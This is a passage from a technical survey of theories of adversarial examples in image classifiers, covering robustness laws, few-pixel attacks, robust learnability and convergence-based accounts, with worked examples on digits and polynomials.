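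These calculations compare two classifiers on the same inputs without using true labels. They show that when the data have no variance in some direction, the linear class contains classifiers that make identical predictions on the data but differ greatly in robustness. Strong adversarial examples are therefore possible in this class but not inevitable, and the learning rule determines which classifier we get.

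For the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns an image to the category whose average image is closer. The angle between the two weight vectors was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. The classifier with the weakest penalty depended heavily on directions in which digits hardly vary. It fitted nearly all the training images but did worse on new ones, and the changes needed to fool it were smaller and more like noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

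Preprocessing had an even larger effect. Rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance produced a classifier with a test error of only 1.5%, yet moving an image by a distance on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to make it misclassify the image. This figure is partly an artefact, because the rescaling magnified tiny numerical errors in directions that should have had no variance. But the classifier was still linear in the original pixels and was trained on the same images and labels, so the hypothesis class alone could hardly explain the difference.

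Tanay and Griffin suspect that networks have a non-linear version of this tilt, which resembles the later dimpled manifold account. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The tilt has a different mechanism from the one Melamed and colleagues found in directions with no variance, where the random starting weights remain. In the experiments on raw digits, the linear classifiers never tilted along such directions, because these can't help fit the training data.

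A variant of the black-and-white problem shows why a learner would tilt a boundary. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept their labels, so the best possible error rate was 2.5%. A regularised classifier got 2.2% of the training images wrong and deviated from the nearest-centroid rule by only 3°. A classifier that had to get every training image right also had to fit the meaningless labels on the noise images. It deviated by 87°, and barely visible changes were enough to make it misclassify images.

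### As many pixels as categories

Shamir and colleagues derived the existence of adversarial examples in ReLU networks from the networks' piecewise-linear form. If a network distinguishes m categories, they argue, an attacker can usually move any input into any chosen category by changing about m input values. This number doesn't depend on the network's depth or width, or on how many values the input has.

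Shamir and colleagues begin with flat boundaries. Twenty of these can divide a high-dimensional space into about a million cells, each defined by which side of each boundary it lies on. If an attacker moves far enough in one direction, that direction alone determines the final side of every boundary, regardless of the starting point. The attacker therefore needs a direction that leads to the right combination of sides and changes few coordinates. Shamir and colleagues estimated that changing two coordinates is typically enough once the input has more than about 250. In a test with random boundaries and exactly 250 coordinates, pairs of coordinates reached about 35% of the possible combinations, and the share rose quickly as they added coordinates.

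If a network with ten categories is linear everywhere, an attacker can usually produce any chosen set of ten scores by changing only ten pixels. The scores give ten linear equations in the ten pixel values, which normally have a solution.

A real network is linear only within each region, so the attacker has to proceed in stages. Let x be the image to alter and y any image that the network puts in the target category. As we blend x into y, the network's ten scores trace a path from those of x to those of y. The attacker follows this path by changing only the ten chosen pixels. Within a region, the attacker solves the ten equations to find the next change. When a neuron switches on or off, the equations change and the attacker solves them again. If the attacker reaches the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in only ten pixels. The Hamming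 distance counts each of these pixels once, even if the attacker adjusted them thousands of times.

Sometimes an attacker who crosses the edge of a region and follows the equations on the far side ends up back where they came from. One additional pixel gives enough freedom to avoid this, so the predicted number of pixels becomes m + 1. The steps might also shrink and stall before reaching the target, and Shamir and colleagues couldn't prove that this never happens. They tried the method on a digit classifier with 256 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 95.7%. By changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, they got the network to classify a 7 as every other digit. Many runs stalled, and with ten pixels they found no examples.

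This doesn't depend on the correct labels, because the attacker needs only an image that the network assigns to the target category, correctly or not. Shamir and colleagues infer that adversarial training can't remove such examples, since it changes neither the number of categories nor the network's piecewise-linear form.

The argument assumes that pixels can take any real value, unlike in the usual setting, so the solution may require pixels darker than black or brighter than white. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, with values kept between 0 and 1, the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues needed 128 changes. The argument also fails for Euclidean distance and the maximum norm, because many small adjustments to the same pixels can add up to a large one.

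Shamir and colleagues also assume that the equations always have a solution, because a random square matrix is almost never singular. In a ReLU network, this assumption can fail over whole regions of input space. If a layer has fewer active neurons than there are categories, the attacker can't adjust all the scores independently. In the extreme case, the network is constant around its training images, so small changes to them don't affect the scores.

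### The price of fitting noise smoothly

In the black-and-white problem, fitting meaningless labels produced a fragile classifier. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general result of this kind, in which the loss of robustness depends on the number of parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. If the score must fall from 1 to 0 before the prediction flips, a function with Lipschitz constant L tolerates any change to the input smaller than 1/L.

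The theorem concerns n independent training examples, with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1, and a class whose members have p parameters. It has three conditions. A small change in the parameters must change the function only slightly, and no parameter may be larger than some polynomial in n and d. The labels must be noisy, so that their variance at a given input averages some σ² above zero. Finally, the input distribution must be isoperimetric, or a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, in the sense that for every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

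P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. A uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 satisfies this. Then, with high probability, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a training error below σ² means that the function has fitted some of the noise.

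The formula comes from considering one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before a coin toss sets each label. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function almost constant on typical inputs. With L = 1, c = 1 and d = 3,072, its value is within 0.06 of its average on more than 99% of inputs. The function therefore can't often be near both 1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function is near it is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n training points need that value, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

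A class of N functions raises this probability by at most a factor of N. A class with p parameters is infinite, but similar parameters give similar functions, so a finite grid of parameter values approximates it, with log N roughly equal to p. A fit remains very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million. By this rule, a class needs about that many parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 1. About 50,000 parameters are normally enough to fit the labels when smoothness is not required, but the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then √3,072, or about 55.

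Bubeck and Sellke also show that the rule can't be much stricter. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so we can place a smooth bump of the required height at each training point and leave the function at zero elsewhere. The resulting function fits any labels and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Storing the n positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 153.65 million in the example.

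The theorem requires noisy labels and a function that fits them. The average label can be any function of the input, and the bound depends on the labels only through σ and ε. Without noise, there is no such bound. For example, the black-and-white problem has a robust linear classifier with 10,001 parameters that fits any number of training images perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke mention that stopping training before the network begins to fit the noise also avoids the bound.

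### How far the law applies to images

The figure of 153.6 million shows how the requirement scales, but nobody has proved that smaller networks fail on CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit but unoptimised constants. Even for Gaussian inputs and pure-noise labels that the function fits perfectly, its bound guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 only if the class has at most about 150 parameters.

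The dependence on d also requires isoperimetry, but Prescott and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 and found regions that grow far more slowly than they would in isoperimetric distributions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They proved a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, for inputs in any bounded region, again with polynomially bounded weights. The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit then falls to the order of n, or 50,000. Mixtures of isoperimetric distributions are more flexible than a single one, and Peter weakens the condition in other ways, but we don't know whether photographs satisfy any of these versions.

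Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with experiments on handwritten digits by Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around three million. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the formula gives 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the result to between one and ten million. They call the comparison highly speculative, in part because the experiments used the maximum norm and measured accuracy on new images. The effective dimension can also vary by a factor of ten, so the agreement is weak evidence. By the same reasoning, they suggest that a robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion.

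Size alone doesn't make a network robust either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023) on models that train only the last layer on top of random features. By that paper's measure, these models remain fragile however many parameters they have.

A large Lipschitz constant shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any input that occurs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that most inputs are vulnerable.

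von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address this by bounding the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In Peter's summary, the bound covers classifiers that fit all n training labels and come from a finite class with e^p members, where p is at least n. Their average distance to the boundary is at most of the order of p/(n√d). For p = n, this is 1/√d, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Getting an average distance of order 1 would take a p of about n√d, or 2.8 million, far less than nd but still much more than n.

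The limit on parameter size is necessary too, because a single real number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, whose value selects a function from a very large list. With high probability, some function in the list fits at least three quarters of the random labels and has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the number of examples.

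Shmalo (2026) proved in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* that two-layer ReLU networks have no such loophole. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope of its output can change by at most 2L where a neuron switches on. We can therefore rewrite the network with bounded weights, however large the original ones are. If a network with m neurons fits n training examples, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. A smooth fit thus needs roughly one neuron per training example, and about two per example are enough when the data are high-dimensional and well separated.

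### Stable networks outside the chosen architecture

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, reach a similar conclusion about networks of a fixed architecture. They prove that for some classification problems, any procedure that trains such networks yields an inaccurate or unstable network, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. Unlike the argument by Shamir and colleagues, this result depends on true labels, because accuracy is part of the claim.

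So for these problems, proving that a good network exists doesn't help a developer who has already fixed the architecture. Bastounis and colleagues then ask whether any algorithm could compute the stable networks. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had raised a related difficulty in their work on computational constraints, but the obstacle there was running time.

### Learning a robust member of the class

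A learner also needs enough data to find a robust classifier. The amount needed can be defined only with labels, because a constant classifier is stable without any data.

Learning theorists usually measure the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d numbers, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough labelled examples can find a member whose ordinary error is close to the lowest in the class. Bubeck and Sellke cite a theorem by Gao and colleagues (2019) that connects VC dimension with their own law: any class that can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs has a VC dimension at least of order nd.

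Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) adapted the VC dimension to attacks in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. A classifier succeeds on a labelled input if it gives the correct label at every point the attacker can move the input to. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled inputs on which members of the class can produce every pattern of successes and failures. For linear classifiers and an attacker limited by a norm, it is again d + 1. Such an attacker therefore doesn't make the linear class harder to learn in this sense, although the best linear classifier may still be vulnerable to attack. For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

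Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that any class with finite VC dimension can be robustly learned if the learner may return a function from outside the class. For some of these classes, a learner that must return a function from the class will fail.

A toy class illustrates the reason. Take 1,000 inputs, far apart, whose correct label is plus, even after any permitted change. Each classifier in the class labels everything plus except one point near each of 500 of these inputs, which it wrongly labels minus. The class has one classifier for every choice of 500 inputs, and no two classifiers share a flawed point, so its VC dimension is only 1. Suppose the data come from just 500 of the inputs, all equally likely, and the learner isn't told which. One classifier in the class has all its flaws near the other 500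 inputs, so it is perfectly robust on this distribution.

After seeing 100 of the relevant inputs, the learner can avoid classifiers with flaws near those. But any remaining classifier has 500 flaws spread over the other 900 inputs, and the learner can't tell which 400 of these inputs are relevant. On average, about 222 of the flaws will be near relevant inputs, which gives an error under attack of 44%. With enough examples the learner would succeed here, so the theorem uses an infinite class that contains ever larger versions of the same problem.

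If the learner may return a classifier outside the class, it can achieve perfect robustness with a majority vote of three classifiers from the class. Each flawed point belongs to only one of the three, so the vote outputs plus everywhere. The vote is not in the class, because every member has 500 flaws. The general learning rule that Montasser and colleagues propose also returns a majority vote.

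## Pointwise convergence and the points a learning rule gets wrong

A learning rule may return a function that is badly wrong in a few small places, even if the hypothesis class contains a robust classifier and the learner has plenty of data. Barati and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise this way because a learner's output approaches the right function pointwise but not uniformly. Convergence is pointwise if the error at each input shrinks to zero, and uniform if the largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero. With pointwise convergence alone, large errors can remain somewhere at every stage of learning, as long as they keep moving to new places.

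### Two polynomials through the same two points

Their example again has inputs between 0 and 1 and the training points 0 (minus) and 1 (plus). The class consists of all polynomials of degree n or less, and the sign of the polynomial is the prediction. The maximum-margin learning rule writes each polynomial as a weighted sum of fixed functions called features. It then chooses the smallest weights for which the polynomial's value is at most −1 at 0 and at least 1 at 1. Two sets of features can express the same polynomials and still lead the rule to choose different ones.

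The Bernstein features of degree 3 are (1 − x)³, 3x(1 − x)², 3x²(1 − x) and x³. Only (1 − x)³ is nonzero at x = 0, and only x³ is nonzero at x = 1, so the rule gives the other two zero weight and returns x³ − (1 − x)³. This function increases throughout and changes sign only at x = 0.5.

The Chebyshev features are easier to write with u = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. They are 1, u, 2u² − 1 and 4u³ − 3u. The features 1 and 2u² − 1 have the same value at both training points, so they can't help to separate them. The other two are equally useful, and the rule gives each a weight of ½. The result is

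½u + ½(4u³ − 3u) = u(2u² − 1),

which is −1 at the minus point and 1 at the plus point, as required. But it switches sign three times, at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Between 0.146 and 0.854 it has the opposite sign to the Bernstein classifier (except at 0.5, where both are zero), so the two disagree on 71% of the interval although both fit the training data perfectly.

As n increases over the odd numbers, the difference between the two scores tends to zero at every input. The scores are equal at 0 and 1, and both tend to zero everywhere in between. However, the largest difference grows from 0.67 at degree 3 to about 1.22 at high degrees, and it occurs closer to the ends of the interval. So the convergence is pointwise but not uniform, as Barati and colleagues say.

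It's less clear that this explains the wrong predictions. A prediction depends only on the sign of the score, and two scores that both converge to zero can keep opposite signs as the degree grows. The classifiers disagree on 37% of the interval at degree 5 and on 60% at degree 7, and the share approaches one half at higher degrees. The Chebyshev predictions therefore don't converge to the Bernstein predictions, even pointwise.

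Uniform convergence doesn't explain the Bernstein classifier's good behaviour either. Its scores tend to −1 at 0, to 1 at 1 and to zero in between, and continuous functions can't converge uniformly to a function with such jumps. *An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2022) uses xⁿ as an example of a sequence that fails to converge uniformly, and the Bernstein classifier is xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ. Bernstein polynomials do converge uniformly to any continuous function when built from its values at n + 1 equally spaced points, but that is a different procedure from fitting two labels with the smallest weights. In this example, the Bernstein classifier is robust because its predicted label switches only once.

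### Where the training points lie

In a second version of the example, Barati and colleagues fix the degree at 30, use only the Chebyshev features and add training points. They label each new point by the nearer of the two original ones, so points below 0.5 are minus and points above it are plus. With equally spaced points, the learned classifier keeps oscillating even when there are many more points than the degree. With points on a Chebyshev grid, it settles down once there are more than about 30 of them.

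We get a Chebyshev grid by spacing points equally around a half-circle and dropping them straight down onto its diameter, which crowds them towards the two ends. The Chebyshev features also oscillate fastest there. The degree-30 feature changes sign twice between 0 and 0.017, the gap between the first two of 60 equally spaced points. The training data can't constrain a swing that starts and ends inside a gap. A Chebyshev grid of 60 points has five points in the same stretch. The swings of a degree-n feature are about 1/n² wide near the ends, so we would need about n² equally spaced points, or several hundred here, to catch them.

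Barati and colleagues assert without proof that the Chebyshev grid guarantees uniform convergence. The guarantee can't hold for the labelling itself, because the labelling jumps from −1 to 1 at the midpoint and any continuous function is off by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. The experiment does show that the same class, learning rule and labelling can give a good or a bad classifier depending on where the training points are.

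### Scoring a classifier against itself

Barati and colleagues use this observation to define optimal training points, which are meant to lie exactly where the errors would otherwise be largest. Suppose that a function h in the class supplies the labels, and let ĥ be the function that the learning rule returns after seeing h at a set X of training points. The error ĥ − h is largest at peaks and troughs, where its gradient is zero, or on the edge of the input space. The optimal training points are the edge of the input space together with the set X that minimises the size of this gradient, summed over the points of X and over all functions h in the class.

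Nobody can compute this for a realistic class, so they replace it with something simpler. Let L(a, b) be the loss for output a when the label is b. The hard training points are the inputs that maximise the average of

L(h(x), h(x))

over functions h drawn at random from the class. The adversarial training points of a single classifier h maximise the same quantity for that h alone. In both cases the label is the classifier's own output. Barati and colleagues say that they leave out the true labels to make explicit that the phenomenon doesn't depend on them.

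The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y h(x)) for label y and score h(x). Using the score as its own label gives max(0, 1 − h(x)²), which is largest where h(x) = 0, so this selects points on the decision boundary. For a network that outputs a probability for each category, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The cross-entropy of a set of probabilities with itself is its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when all categories are equally likely.

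With more than two categories, an input off the decision boundary can have higher entropy than one on it. With five categories, for example, an input with probabilities of 50% for each of two categories is on the boundary and has an entropy of 0.69. An input with 30% for one category and 17.5% for each of the others isn't on the boundary, because one category is clearly the most likely, but its entropy is 1.58. Optimizing the objective therefore leads toward inputs for which the classifier spreads probability across all the categories.

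The step from the optimal points to this objective is the weakest part of the argument. The original definition compares the learned function with the one that supplied the labels, whereas L(h(x), h(x)) contains only one function. In the degree-3 example, the Chebyshev classifier differs most from the Bernstein classifier at 0.211 and 0.789, but the hinge objective selects the Chebyshev classifier's three zeros. The zeros at 0.146 and 0.854 are reasonably close to the points of greatest difference, but at the third zero, 0.5, the two functions are equal. Barati and colleagues regard the Bernstein classifier as robust, yet it also has an adversarial training point at 0.5. Any continuous score that takes both signs on a connected input space has such points.

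Real adversarial examples also tend to look different, because networks misclassify many of them with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If a network assigns 95% probability to one of ten categories, the entropy is at most 0.31, compared with 2.30 for a ten-way tie. The objective fits attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the prediction, because those stop just beyond the boundary. Attacks that use their whole budget to raise the loss carry the input well into the wrong category's region, so the objective doesn't fit them.

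In a later experiment, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, 2023) built an image classifier with an extra category that wins whenever all the ordinary outputs are small. They attacked it using 40 gradient steps and changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Between 41% and 47% of the adversarial examples fell into the extra category, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Other attacks gave shares from 25% to 62%. Low outputs are therefore common among adversarial examples, but for most of these attacks more than half of the examples had at least one large output. The training had deliberately pushed natural images out of the low-output region, so the shares may differ for ordinary networks.

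Unlike the prediction-change definition, this one also doesn't require the selected points to be near natural inputs. Maximising the entropy over all possible images may well produce static that no attacker could pass off as a photograph.

### Tests on polynomials and networks

Barati and colleagues averaged 1 − h(x)² over the Chebyshev polynomials up to degree 10 and found that this objective peaks very close to a Chebyshev grid, which is a sensible result. The two ends of the interval have to be added by hand because every polynomial is 1 or −1 there, which makes the objective zero, its lowest value. Leaving these points out made the trained classifier considerably worse.

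They then generated a random network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons, tanh activation and five output categories. A map of its output entropy showed the decision boundaries, along with some light and dark patches that didn't follow them. To find the hard training points, they treated each neuron in the last hidden layer as a separate hypothesis. The resulting map looked very different from the map of the network itself. So one set of points works for the whole class of polynomials, but the best points for a network depend on the individual network and even on the layer. Barati and colleagues conclude that their account can't explain the well-known fact that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

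Their last experiment used the objective as a defence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on a third of MNIST. At each step they moved the current batch of images slightly towards the hard training points and trained on the moved images as well. They trained a second network of the same shape on all of MNIST in the ordinary way. The defended network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on unaltered images and more accurate under attack, and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial examples made for the defended network also fooled the ordinary one, but not the other way round.

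The only attack in this test was a single gradient step. A network can learn to resist one step while remaining vulnerable to an attack that takes many, so the result doesn't establish much robustness. The test also lacked a comparison with ordinary adversarial training, so we can't tell whether leaving the labels out of the objective helped or hurt. The search started from training images and so stayed close to natural inputs, although the definition doesn't require this.

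### Holomorphic hypotheses

In 2022, Barati and colleagues tried to repair the account of transfer by moving to complex numbers. A function is holomorphic if it has a complex derivative everywhere in its domain, which is a much stronger condition than being smooth. For example, if a sequence of holomorphic functions converges uniformly on every closed and bounded part of the domain, its derivatives converge too, which isn't true of real functions.

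They call a class normal if every consistent learning rule (one whose error rate approaches the best possible as data accumulate) eventually returns functions close to a single limit, with high probability. They prove that the square-integrable holomorphic functions form a normal class, and that their derivatives do too. If networks with different activations represent functions from such a class, they end up with similar values and gradients, so an attack on one should follow nearly the same path on another.

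Another theorem in the paper concerns where a non-robust rule fails. It uses Steven Krantz's result that if a sequence of holomorphic functions converges pointwise, the limit is holomorphic on a dense open set, and the convergence is uniform on closed and bounded parts of that set. A set is dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point. Barati and colleagues infer that a non-robust holomorphic classifier is robust on a dense open set, and take this to explain why networks seem robust almost everywhere. But a dense open set can have a very small total length. If we put an interval around every fraction between 0 and 1, starting with a width of 0.005 and halving the width each time, the intervals form a dense open set with a total length of at most 0.01, and the theorem would allow the classifier to fail on the other 99%.

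The paper's remedy is to minimise the Dirichlet energy, the integral of the squared gradient over the whole input space. The theorem is that a learning rule for square-integrable holomorphic functions is robust if it minimises this energy. The proof assumes that the true labelling divides the space into finitely many regions and that the training set has at least one point in each.

In the two-point example, the energy does distinguish the classifiers. It is 4, the minimum, for the straight line 2x − 1, 4.2 for the degree-3 Bernstein classifier, and 16.8 for the Chebyshev one. We don't need any labels to calculate these numbers. Barati and colleagues also tested polynomial classifiers of small digit images, and the low-energy version was more robust to one-step attacks made for a neural network. They left training neural networks this way to future work.

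For real-valued functions of many inputs, low energy does not guarantee a reliable region of any given size around each training point. A function can be zero nearly everywhere but have a narrow cone of height 1 or −1 at each training point. If a cone has radius s, the squared gradient inside it is 1/s², but in 3,072 dimensions the cone's volume is proportional to s^3072, so its energy is proportional to s^3070. Narrower cones can therefore fit any labels with almost no energy, while the reliable region around each training point shrinks to nothing. Bubeck and Sellke made a similar remark about average squared gradients. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because holomorphic functions are too rigid to have isolated cones, but it casts doubt on whether the theorem extends to ordinary networks.

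### Continuity as the obstacle

Barati and colleagues later traced the problem to continuity. A network's score changes continuously with its input, but they argue that a classifier that is both robust and accurate may have to be discontinuous. If so, networks can't converge to it uniformly, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. They could still converge pointwise, which could make test results look good.

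Barati and colleagues' main theorem concerns decision boundaries that locally look like the zeros of a holomorphic function. The input space must be a domain of holomorphy, a type of complex domain that includes all convex ones. Under these conditions, a continuous classifier with the required accuracy exists if and only if a single holomorphic function on the whole domain has exactly that boundary as its zeros. The local functions may fail to fit together if the domain has holes. They suggest that natural images may occupy a region with holes, although the cube of all possible images has none.

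The conditions exclude the most familiar kind of boundary, one that divides the space into a plus side and a minus side. In one complex dimension, for example, the zeros of a nonconstant holomorphic function are isolated points, and removing isolated points from a plane doesn't divide it. When a boundary does divide the space, the distance to the boundary, given the sign of the correct label, is always a continuous score. This score is close to zero near the boundary, so it isn't uniformly close to the labels 1 and −1, but its predictions are right everywhere off the boundary.

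The evidence for the idea therefore comes mainly from experiments. Barati and colleagues trained one classifier on natural images, another on adversarial examples that had fallen into the low-output category, and a third on both. If continuity is the obstacle, the third should do worse than a system that switches between the first two.

| Test accuracy | MNIST, natural | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, natural | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial |
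|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on natural images | 89.0% | 0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Trained on both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

The combined classifier was worse by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. That is a small loss for a single model that replaces two, and limited capacity could explain it as well as continuity could. In another test, with ReLU networks, Barati and colleagues found a statistically significant gap on all four datasets, and no significant gap when the target was a continuous function. But one of these control results, 2.43, was close to the critical value of 2.54.

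The method failed on CIFAR-10. The classifier reached only 25% accuracy, and the attack found no adversarial examples for it. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of their design choices and that the question of continuity remains open without a proof.

### The reference function

Each of these accounts describes an error by comparing the classifier with a reference function, which takes the place of the true labelling used elsewhere. In the two-point example, the reference function is the Bernstein classifier. For the grids, it is the nearest-neighbour labelling, and in the definition of optimal training points, it is the function h that supplied the labels. The 2022 paper uses the classifier that the same rule would return given every labelled input, and the 2023 paper uses the most accurate classifier possible.

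We can't tell from two labels which polynomial is right. If the correct answer switched at 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, the Bernstein classifier would be wrong on 71% of inputs. But we can compare how vulnerable the classifiers are without knowing the correct answer or using any kind of convergence. The Chebyshev classifier switches three times and the Bernstein classifier once, so if an attacker can move an input by up to 0.01, 6% of inputs are vulnerable for the Chebyshev classifier and 2% for the Bernstein classifier, by the prediction-change definition.

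The claim of independence from the true labels is partly right. The reference can be any function in the class, so an argument that works for all of them doesn't depend on which one is the true labelling. But such an argument is about how a learning rule reconstructs functions from samples, and its conclusion is about distance from the chosen reference.

### Uniform convergence of error rates

The term "uniform convergence" has another meaning in learning theory, and the accounts above switch between the two. A class has the uniform convergence property if, with enough training data, the error rate on the training set is close to the true error rate for every member of the class at once. This convergence is uniform over the members of the class, and the error rates are averages over inputs. Uniform convergence of functions means that the scores themselves converge, uniformly over inputs.

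Barati and colleagues write that polynomials of a fixed degree have the uniform convergence property and offer the Bernstein polynomials as evidence. But the Bernstein and Chebyshev classifiers of degree n belong to the same class, so a property of that class can't explain why one oscillates and the other doesn't.

Training error can converge to true error uniformly over a class of classifiers even if the learned classifiers don't converge uniformly to the correct function. Suppose that each classifier in a class labels every number between 0 and 1 plus, except for a single point that it labels minus. Suppose also that the correct label is always plus and that all inputs are equally likely. Every classifier then has a true error rate of zero and makes at most one mistake on 1,000 different training points, so training and true error rates differ by at most 0.1% for all classifiers at once.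 Yet whichever classifier the learner returns is wrong at one point, however much data the learner has. The reverse implication fails too. A rule that always happens to return the correct function trivially converges uniformly to it, even if the rule chooses from the class of all possible labellings, which doesn't have the uniform convergence property.

The same gap affects a theorem in the 2022 paper. Barati and colleagues call a learning rule robust if any two sufficiently large training sets lead it to nearly the same function, with the difference measured at the worst input. They claim that a rule is robust if it is a nonuniform learner, meaning that the amount of data it needs may depend on the target function but not on the input distribution. The proof assumes that such a rule's outputs converge as functions, but learnability only controls error rates. The definition is also odd, because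 a rule that ignores its data and always returns the oscillating Chebyshev polynomial satisfies it, while a sensible rule may not. For example, a sensible rule would produce different classifiers from a thousand training points below 0.5 and a thousand above it.

Uniform convergence of error rates can fail even for rules that work well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved this for a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the correct label and a large number, D, that contain only random noise. The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on m training points. The informative coordinates then move every input's score by 4 in the correct direction. The noise weights are the sum of the training points' noise, with each point's noise multiplied by the sign of its label,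 so a training point's own noise moves its score about 32 further in that direction. On a new input, the noise moves the score randomly, typically by about 32√(m/D). With 1,000 training points and a million noise coordinates, that is about 1, well below 4, so the classifier is nearly always right on new inputs.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives an equally probable set, but the scores on this set are about 4 − 32 = −28 in the correct direction, so the classifier gets every point wrong. Any bound that covers all typical training sets and all the classifiers the rule might return must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100% between training and true error. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that this holds even if we discard every classifier that the rule never returns.

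Each reversed point lies about 11 from the original, twice the input's own length, so these points aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. In a second experiment, with much smaller moves, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 points to 65,000. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it the correct label for its new position, the network misclassified all of them.

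The network makes these errors by keeping its prediction the same when a training point is moved onto the nearest part of the other sphere. Its boundary bulges outwards around each training point and encloses that part. The training points are therefore vulnerable under the error-region definition but not under the prediction-change definition, so we need the labels to detect the failure in this experiment. The experiment seems close to Barati's idea of a function that is right nearly everywhere and wrong at scattered points.

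Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but fluctuate microscopically in improbable regions, at places that depend on the training set. Their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error can be above or below the training error. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works when the training includes explicit regularisation.

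Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect on the spheres to a single constant. They studied infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, in which only the output has a bias term. Without any bias, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so the network can't change its answer between two spheres along the same direction. With an output bias of typical size β, moving a point x from radius r to radius r′ changes its score from f(x) to

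(r′/r)·f(x) + β²γ·(1 − r′/r),

where γ depends on the training set and the network but not on x.

The experiments used spheres of radius 1 and 1.11. A training point on the inner sphere has a score of 1, and moving it to the outer sphere changes its score to 1.11 − 0.11β²γ. The correct label there is minus, so the network classifies the moved point correctly only if β²γ is above 10.1. For points that start on the outer sphere, the threshold is 9.1. As β²γ increases, accuracy on the moved points should therefore jump from zero to the share of points that started on the outer sphere, and then to 100%. The measured jumps occurred at the predicted values. As the training set grows, β²γ rises towards about 19, at least for an averaged version of the network with equally many points on each sphere, so the errors disappear with enough data. A larger output bias removed them without extra data, both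 in the infinite networks and in ordinary ones with 1,000 neurons per layer.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the distance from the centre matters, and that it doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. Their analysis doesn't cover the linear example, where the learner has no bias to adjust and the failure comes from memorised noise.

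## Where adversarial points are predicted to lie, and what measurements show

The accounts so far disagree about where adversarial points lie. Researchers can test these predictions on trained networks, mostly without knowing any correct labels.

| Predicted location | Account | What we should find |
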